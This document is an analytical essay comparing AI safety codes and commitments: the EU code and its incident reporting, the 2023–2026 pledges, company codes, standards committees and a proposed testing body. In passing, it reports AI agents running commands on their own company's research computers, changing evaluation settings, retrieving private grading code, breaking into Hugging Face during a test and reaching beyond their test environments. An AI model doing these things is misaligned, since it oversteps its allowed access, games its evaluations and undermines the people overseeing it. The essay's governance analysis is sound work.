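The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office as well as to the public. Benifei's complaint about the company blog post could still be accurate if the formal report came later. The AI Office does not seem to have published the report, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

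Experts also disagree about whether OpenAI had to file a serious incident report. Herbosch argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report.

Part of the difficulty is that the code sets reporting deadlines for events that may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The chairs added cybersecurity breaches to the list of events with reporting deadlines, but under their glossary the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that a break-in which destroyed nothing was not a serious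 incident, so the five-day deadline never began. The AI Office could reply that breaking into a company's servers is serious harm to property. Both readings are defensible until the AI Office publishes guidance or a court decides.

A later case showed the same gap more clearly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did not formally report a security incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have broken the rule, or the incident may have fallen below the threshold.

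Events that stay inside a company are even less likely to reach the AI Office. On 19 July, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *AI #195*. If nobody outside was harmed, this was probably at most what the code calls a near miss, which companies don't have to report individually. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its framework and update its report on a model already on sale, so the AI Office might eventually hear about it, but only if the company decides the event undermined its earlier judgement.

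Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The next edition of the code could require a short notice whenever a model gets out of its test environment or interferes with its own monitoring, even if no one was harmed. A company can check fairly quickly whether either has happened, but it may argue for months about whether any harm was serious.

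The code has already given the AI Office a basis for its questions. The office's requests to the two companies covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, according to remarks by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen quoted in Bot Mutiny. The safety chapter has detailed measures on all three, so the companies can't easily claim they didn't know what the office expected.

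## How other AI safety commitments were led and written

The European code is more detailed than any other safety text that the leading AI companies have signed together. The reason may be its independent chairs, the law behind it, or both. Many of the same companies have also signed texts drafted by government officials, a conference organiser and one of their own chief executives. Comparing these texts gives some idea of what outside drafters achieve without a law, and of what companies write when they draft the commitments themselves.

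### What became of the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises at the White House. Among other things, they agreed to have outsiders test their models, to protect the models' weights from theft and to report publicly what each major new model could and couldn't do. Biden administration officials negotiated the wording with the companies, and nine more companies joined over the next year. The text had no deadlines, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises.

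In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani (a vice-chair of the European code) and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had disclosed. The average score was slightly above 50%, although OpenAI scored 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These figures probably understate what companies did, because a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it got no credit.

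In May 2024, 16 companies, several of them new, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments had negotiated the text with them, and four more companies signed later. Each company promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, a safety policy stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

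Based on METR's December 2025 comparison, about 60% of the 20 signatories had published a policy ten months after the deadline, and perhaps 45% had published one with the kind of threshold they had promised. No government is known to have taken any action over the others.

The Seoul text was at least easier to check than the White House one. Signatories agreed to produce a particular document by a particular date, so anyone could see who had kept that part of the promise.

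### The accord that Meta's chief executive drafted

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety text with President Trump. News reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

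Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the Trump AI accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he sent the text round before the White House lunch where companies agreed to it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and he and government officials helped shape the wording. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

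*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee make sure that staff fix any problems.

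Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. The method works well for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but less well for checking whether those procedures are adequate. The accord lets the company choose the test. If its only control against hacking is one weak monthly test, an auditor can confirm that the test takes place on schedule and that somebody reads the results.

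The accord is more direct than the European code about unintended access to technical systems. It instructs companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The European code's safety chapter, drafted by nine safety experts, covers this only through its general duties. Timing explains this difference better than drafting skill does. Zuckerberg wrote the accord after the attacks of 2026, when three of the signatories, including his own company, had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

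Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories and the government also disagreed about its purpose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now taking responsibility for safety.

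The White House has since added dates. Its AI task force expects companies to have internal safety teams and agreements with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The consequences of missing these dates are not known. Still, outsiders will be able to count which companies have taken each step, as they could after Seoul.

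The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The European code's definition of "best practice" depends on what the leading providers accept, so six American companies could influence what some of its clauses require without commenting on any draft.

### Ten principles from a foundation, and Microsoft's own code

The Ditchley Foundation, an outside non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, wrote the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The talks took about two months and included, in the king's words, "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

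The resulting ten principles cover subjects such as human control, fairness, dignity and the environment. Under the principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". A company could sign this commitment in good faith and change nothing, because it specifies no test, date or person responsible. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

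Microsoft wrote its code of conduct alone and released a draft on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes a chain of command and constraints meant to keep people in control of the models. A code written by one company can be more exact than one that several companies sign, because its drafters know the models and don't have to satisfy a competitor. But Microsoft can also rewrite the code whenever it becomes inconvenient.

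### Six texts compared

| Text | Who wrote it | Who could block it | How specific it is | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US officials, in talks with the companies | Officials; each company for itself | Eight promises without deadlines | No official checker; researchers use public evidence | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean officials, in talks with the companies | Officials; each company for itself | One dated duty, to publish a policy; companies set their own limits | No official checker; researchers compare the policies | Bad publicity |
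| White House accord, September 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | The president; each company for itself | Four layers of control; dates added two months later | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No known penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation | Each company for itself | Ten broad principles | No known checker | Unclear |
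| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft | 37 pages about its own models | No known outside checker | Microsoft decides |
| European code, 2025 | Thirteen independent experts | The Commission; each company for itself | Detailed duties, many with deadlines | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Investigation and possible fines under the AI Act |

In the United States, a company that breaks these commitments risks slightly more than bad publicity, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Publicly promising outside testing and then skipping it might count as deception. But nobody seems to have brought such a case over these commitments, and Duball points out that Trump left the agency out when he listed those that would deal with misuse of AI.

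The European code is the most specific of the texts that companies signed together, and the only one with an authority that can punish a company. The AI Act, the only statute behind any of the six, had already set the duties, so the chairs had to explain how to meet them. They had nine months to do so, while Zuckerberg's draft took about a week. The code's specificity and enforcement therefore can't be credited to the chairs alone.

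The other texts can't show what the same thirteen experts would have written without a law to implement. They might have produced something like the Dumfries principles, because companies could have rejected anything stricter without consequence.

Meta refused to sign the code that independent experts wrote but signed the accord that its own chief executive wrote. Companies may prefer rules they write themselves, but Meta would have made the same choices if it cared only about enforcement, because the code exposed it to checks by a regulator and the accord did not.

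### The closest pair

Of these commitments, the White House accord and the Dumfries principles come closest to differing mainly in who led them. An AI company's chief executive drafted one, and an outside foundation drafted the other. At least four companies (Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI) signed both within about ten weeks. Neither text was backed by law or stated a penalty.

Outside leadership is not enough to produce demanding rules. The Dumfries text had outside leadership, but the accord is more specific, with its auditors and board committees, and now has deadlines.

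This comparison doesn't show that executives write better safety rules. The Ditchley Foundation wanted principles that covered everything from human dignity to the environment, while the accord responded to a series of hacking incidents. Ditchley is also not a panel of technical experts, so the comparison tests independence from industry but not expertise. And the accord was backed by a president who could set deadlines afterwards, though he couldn't fine anyone for missing them. The comparison does suggest that an outside drafter with no technical mandate and no authority behind the text is unlikely to get companies to commit to much.

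The two White House texts are less closely matched, since government staff drafted the 2023 text and a company head drafted the 2026 one. In 2023, companies promised to tell the public about their models' abilities and limits. Under the four layers of the 2026 text, reports go to the company's own board. The company drafter may explain this change, but so may a different president and three more years of experience.

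A better test would vary the drafter and the law separately:

| | A law behind the text | No law behind the text |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders hold the pen | European code | Dumfries House Principles |
| Company staff hold the pen, or much of it | European AI standards | White House accord |

The European AI standards would therefore be the most useful comparison, but they are unfinished. If a committee full of company staff also produces detailed duties when a law requires them, the detail in the European code probably comes more from the AI Act than from the independence of its chairs. An early sign of this is the first of these standards to go out for public comment, in October 2025, which was a long technical document on how companies should manage quality. But a detailed text can still require little, so independent chairs might affect stringency more than detail.

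### OpenAI's safety committee and its outside chair

A company can also give an outsider power over its decisions rather than over the wording of a safety code. OpenAI already had the kind of board committee that the accord now asks for. Since September 2024, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release until the company deals with the committee's concerns.

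When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's attorney general stated that the committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the business, though he may attend its meetings. This separation partly shields him from colleagues who have to think about revenue.

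Kolter can therefore stop a model's release, whereas the European chairs could only write that a company must not release a model with unacceptable risks.

Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The most promising case came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

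OpenAI does not seem to have said who made that decision. If the committee overruled managers who wanted to go ahead, that would be strong evidence that an outside chair can restrain a company. If the managers decided on their own, two months after their models had attacked Hugging Face, it would be better evidence of the effect of a public scandal. OpenAI could settle the question by stating in one sentence, after each major release decision, whether the committee had asked for a delay or a change.

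The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the committee's power, because it happened during a test. Kolter can stop a release, but a model can do harm before anyone asks to release it. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks, as Basu notes. Either the warnings didn't reach the committee, or it failed to act on them effectively. The accord's design is better here, at least on paper, because the internal team and the outside auditor would report directly to the board committee.

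Kolter also has an outside interest that the European AI Office might have questioned. He co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses. The company gains when developers buy more testing, which could make him stricter. If OpenAI were a customer, he could also be reluctant to upset it. Few people understand attacks on AI systems as well as Kolter does, so excluding him would be a loss, but he should not take part in decisions about which testing companies OpenAI hires.

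The deadline of 31 January 2027 should lead to several more committees of this kind. How much influence their chairs have will depend on who can dismiss them and whether they can see test results that management would rather withhold. A director usually counts as independent simply by not working for the company, even if they owe their seat to the chief executive.

### The committee that writes European AI standards

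In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk. National standards bodies send experts to CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, which drafts by consensus. The committee's chair runs the process and looks for agreement but can't impose wording, so the experts who take part in drafting have more influence over the text than participants had over the European code.

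In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It then complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work, that the Commission had not required the standards bodies to publish the members' names and whom they represented, and that the minutes were secret.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter opening an inquiry, summarises the Commission's earlier response. The Commission said that participants received the minutes and the list of members, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication. It also described the number of civil society experts as exceptionally high for a standards process, and pointed out that it paid for some of their organisations to take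 part.

The Commission's least convincing answer was that it "is not responsible for the content" of the standards or for how the bodies produce them. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them, and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail. The Ombudsman asked 13 questions, including how many members represented industry and whether the Commission would write its own specifications if the standards were deficient. She does not seem to have published a conclusion yet.

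Counting members gives only rough evidence of industry control. Consultants may have public clients, and when a committee decides by consensus, one stubborn expert can have more influence than ten who say little. But a company that sends several people can follow several drafts at once, which a charity with one part-time volunteer can't do. The secrecy makes this worse because critics can't check who proposed a clause. The European code had problems, but its drafters put their names on it and published three drafts.

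A harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of conformity, which a code does not. The standards process therefore gives companies stronger legal protection, even though it involves more company staff and is less open. The complainants wanted the standards bodies to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover balance, conflicts of interest and transparency. That would be a modest change with a large benefit, because outsiders would know who took part.

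The standards have run late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC handed the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and allowed publication after one successful vote by the national bodies instead of the usual two. The new process was closer to the way the European chairs worked, but it had no public call for applicants or published list of drafters.

### A testing body that the companies would pay for

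Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States.

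FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but it doesn't depend on their goodwill. The law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business, a federal agency must approve its rules, and people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board. An AI testing body without these features would resemble FINRA only in being private.

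The number of members matters too. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so hardly any of them could hurt it by leaving. If three AI companies paid equal shares of a testing body's budget, each could threaten to withdraw a third of it. Even a chair with no personal ties to the companies might then hesitate to fail a model.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, told Herrera that companies had talked for years about placing outside evaluators inside their laboratories. He said they still lacked a neutral third party, a definition of the evaluators' work, a start date and an agreement with regulators. Executives also worry that competitors could break US antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together.

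Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that companies should test each other's models, including those of leading Chinese developers. Rivals have the skill and motive to look hard for faults, and both helped the ozone panel. But an AI company that tests a rival's unreleased model also learns trade secrets and benefits if the release is late. A neutral body could use engineers from several companies and exclude them from decisions about their employers' direct competitors.

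Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, warned that outside testers alone can't change what companies do. They also need agreed ways of measuring risk, somewhere to report a failed test and a rule that the company must fix the fault. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require leading developers to work with embedded outside evaluators, but Congress has not passed it. Until it passes such a law, a company whose model fails the industry body's test could release the model anyway, or leave the body before the next test.
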